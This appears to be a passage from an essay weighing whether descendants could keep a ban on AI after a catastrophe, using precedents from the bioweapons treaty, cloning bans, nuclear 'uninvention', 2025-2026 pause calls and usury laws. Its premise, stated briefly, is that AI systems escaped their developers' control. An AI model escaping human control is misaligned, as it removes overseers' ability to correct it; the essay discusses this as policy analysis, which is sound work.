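The treaty banning biological weapons is closer to what an AI agreement would require, because it bound rivals. President Nixon ended the American program in 1969, and the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed the treaty in 1972. The Soviet government then secretly expanded its own program to tens of thousands of workers. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The treaty had no inspectors who could have uncovered the program.

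Historians disagree about how much Nixon gave up by renouncing biological weapons. His advisers thought that the weapons were unreliable in battle, that nuclear weapons already deterred attacks, and that poorer countries might copy a cheap weapon of mass destruction. Historians also disagree about why the Soviet Union built biological weapons. Raymond Garthoff, a historian and former American diplomat, suggested that US intelligence had planted false information that persuaded Soviet leaders the Americans were still working on them. Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas emphasize the role of Soviet biologists, who convinced the leadership that genetic engineering would produce much better weapons. In both accounts, Soviet officials built the weapons even though they understood the danger.

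Bans on human cloning look more like a success. Scientists announced the birth of Dolly, a cloned sheep, in 1997, and dozens of countries soon banned cloning people. Nobody is known to have done it since. But the reward would be small, because most people who want children have easier ways to have them. Cloning also fails often. Chinese researchers who cloned monkeys needed 79 embryos to get two that lived. People do clone pets and livestock, for which there are paying customers.

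Scientists showed less restraint when they saw more to gain. In 2018 He Jiankui, a Chinese researcher, announced that he had edited the genes of twin girls, although scientists broadly agreed that it was too early to try. A Chinese court sent him to prison for three years. The punishment probably discouraged others, and the harm was limited to a few children. With AI, one person who ignored such a consensus might cause another catastrophe.

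### Whether a technology can be uninvented

By destroying skills, a collapse would partly substitute for deliberate restraint in rebuilding AI. Mackenzie and Spinardi argued in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* (1995) that countries could partly "uninvent" nuclear weapons by letting their designers retire without successors. The physics would remain in textbooks, but much of the skill is tacit. Their best evidence is that Soviet designers took four years to copy the American bomb, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to invent it, even though a spy had given them a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the design in June 1945. The British also took longer than the Americans, despite having worked on the American project.

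This is good evidence that a blueprint is not enough, but a weapon that can be reproduced in four years has hardly been uninvented. Part of the Soviet delay came from having to produce plutonium in a country ruined by war. In the 1960s, an American weapons laboratory asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb from public sources, and they produced a credible design in under three years. MacKenzie and Spinardi accept that somebody willing to take shortcuts could build a crude device fairly quickly.

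Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, argues that making disarmament hard to reverse means dismantling a whole system, including its materials, skills and institutions, and the meaning people attach to the weapons. A collapse would destroy most of an AI industry's machines and scatter its experts, but people might still think of AI as the source of their ancestors' wealth. Common Dreams' *Not Stuck With Nuclear Weapons* points out that people drop technologies that are no longer useful, without having to forget them. For example, nobody acted on the physicist Edward Teller's suggestion to dig seaports with hydrogen bombs. This is encouraging for people who think nuclear weapons are useless, but it is less encouraging about AI, which would be useful to almost everyone until it became dangerous.

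### How people responded in 2025 and 2026

Calls to stop building superintelligence are a more direct test, since developers and governments heard them from living experts in their own languages. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely and strong public support. More than 100,000 people signed, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped make modern AI possible. No leading developer stopped, and Microsoft announced a new superintelligence team about two weeks later, though it promised to keep the technology under human control.

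Some company leaders said they would like to slow down but could not do so alone. At Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he would support a pause if every company and country joined it. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said an enforceable agreement with America's rivals would be very hard to reach. If the United States stopped selling chips to those rivals, he added, the race would be between him and Hassabis, and he was confident the two could work something out. The next month, Anthropic dropped an earlier pledge to pause training if its safety measures fell behind. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, said it made little sense to stop alone while competitors were racing ahead.

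Governments were no more willing to halt AI development. The Trump administration called its 2025 AI plan *Winning the Race*, and one of its officials told the United Nations that the United States rejected centralized international control of AI. China proposed a new international organization for AI cooperation, but not a halt. California and New York passed laws that require large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. The laws may help later regulators, but they let development continue.

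These warnings were about a disaster that had not happened and that many experts doubted would happen. Descendants would know that one had happened, which could move many of them from the doubtful rows of the payoff table to the alarmed ones, especially if the record showed that careful people had lost control of their own systems. Those who wanted to build AI would reply, perhaps correctly, that their predecessors had been reckless and that they would do better.

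### Cooperation after a collapse

Whether descendants could keep an agreement would depend on the societies that emerged from the collapse. The philosopher Nick Beckstead warned in 2015 that a global catastrophe could stall or reverse social progress, particularly if it hit open societies hardest. MacAskill expects people to be less trusting and cooperative afterward, and he suspects democracy would be less common. A rough count of 74 major civilizations supports that suspicion, since democracy seems to have arisen independently only about four times, in Greece, India, the Iroquois confederacy and Tlaxcala in Mexico.

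Survivors would not have to invent democracy again, because Australia, New Zealand, Argentina and Uruguay are all democracies and are among the countries most likely to be able to feed themselves through a nuclear winter. If one of them led the recovery, its values might spread along with its machines. That would be good for many reasons, but it would not necessarily slow AI, because the United States was a democracy when its companies led the first race to build it.

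The number of groups able to build AI might matter more than how they were governed. If each had an independent 90 percent chance of heeding the warning, the chance that all would heed it would be 35 percent with ten groups and 73 percent with three. Compliance with an agreement on AI could also be easier to check than it is now. Training a model like GPT-4 on chips like those of 2012 would take an enormous installation, which inspectors could find without satellites. This advantage would shrink as chips improved, so an agreement would work best if countries made it before anyone built a modern chip factory.

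Timing is the main difficulty. The first generations after the catastrophe would be the most willing to ban AI, but they would be unable to build it and would have much more urgent problems. By the time people had computers and could build AI again, nobody would remember the disaster. An early ban would therefore have to survive for perhaps one to five centuries while affecting almost no one, and people would then have to keep obeying it when that meant giving up the benefits of AI.

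Religious prohibitions can last for more than 2,000 years. Many Jews have avoided pork for that long, but doing so requires little sacrifice and has become part of who they are. The medieval Church's ban on lending at interest is a closer parallel to a ban on AI, because lending was profitable. Merchants hid the interest in currency exchanges and late fees, and theologians allowed more and more exceptions. England legalized rates of up to 10 percent in 1545, restored the ban in 1552, and relaxed it again in 1571.
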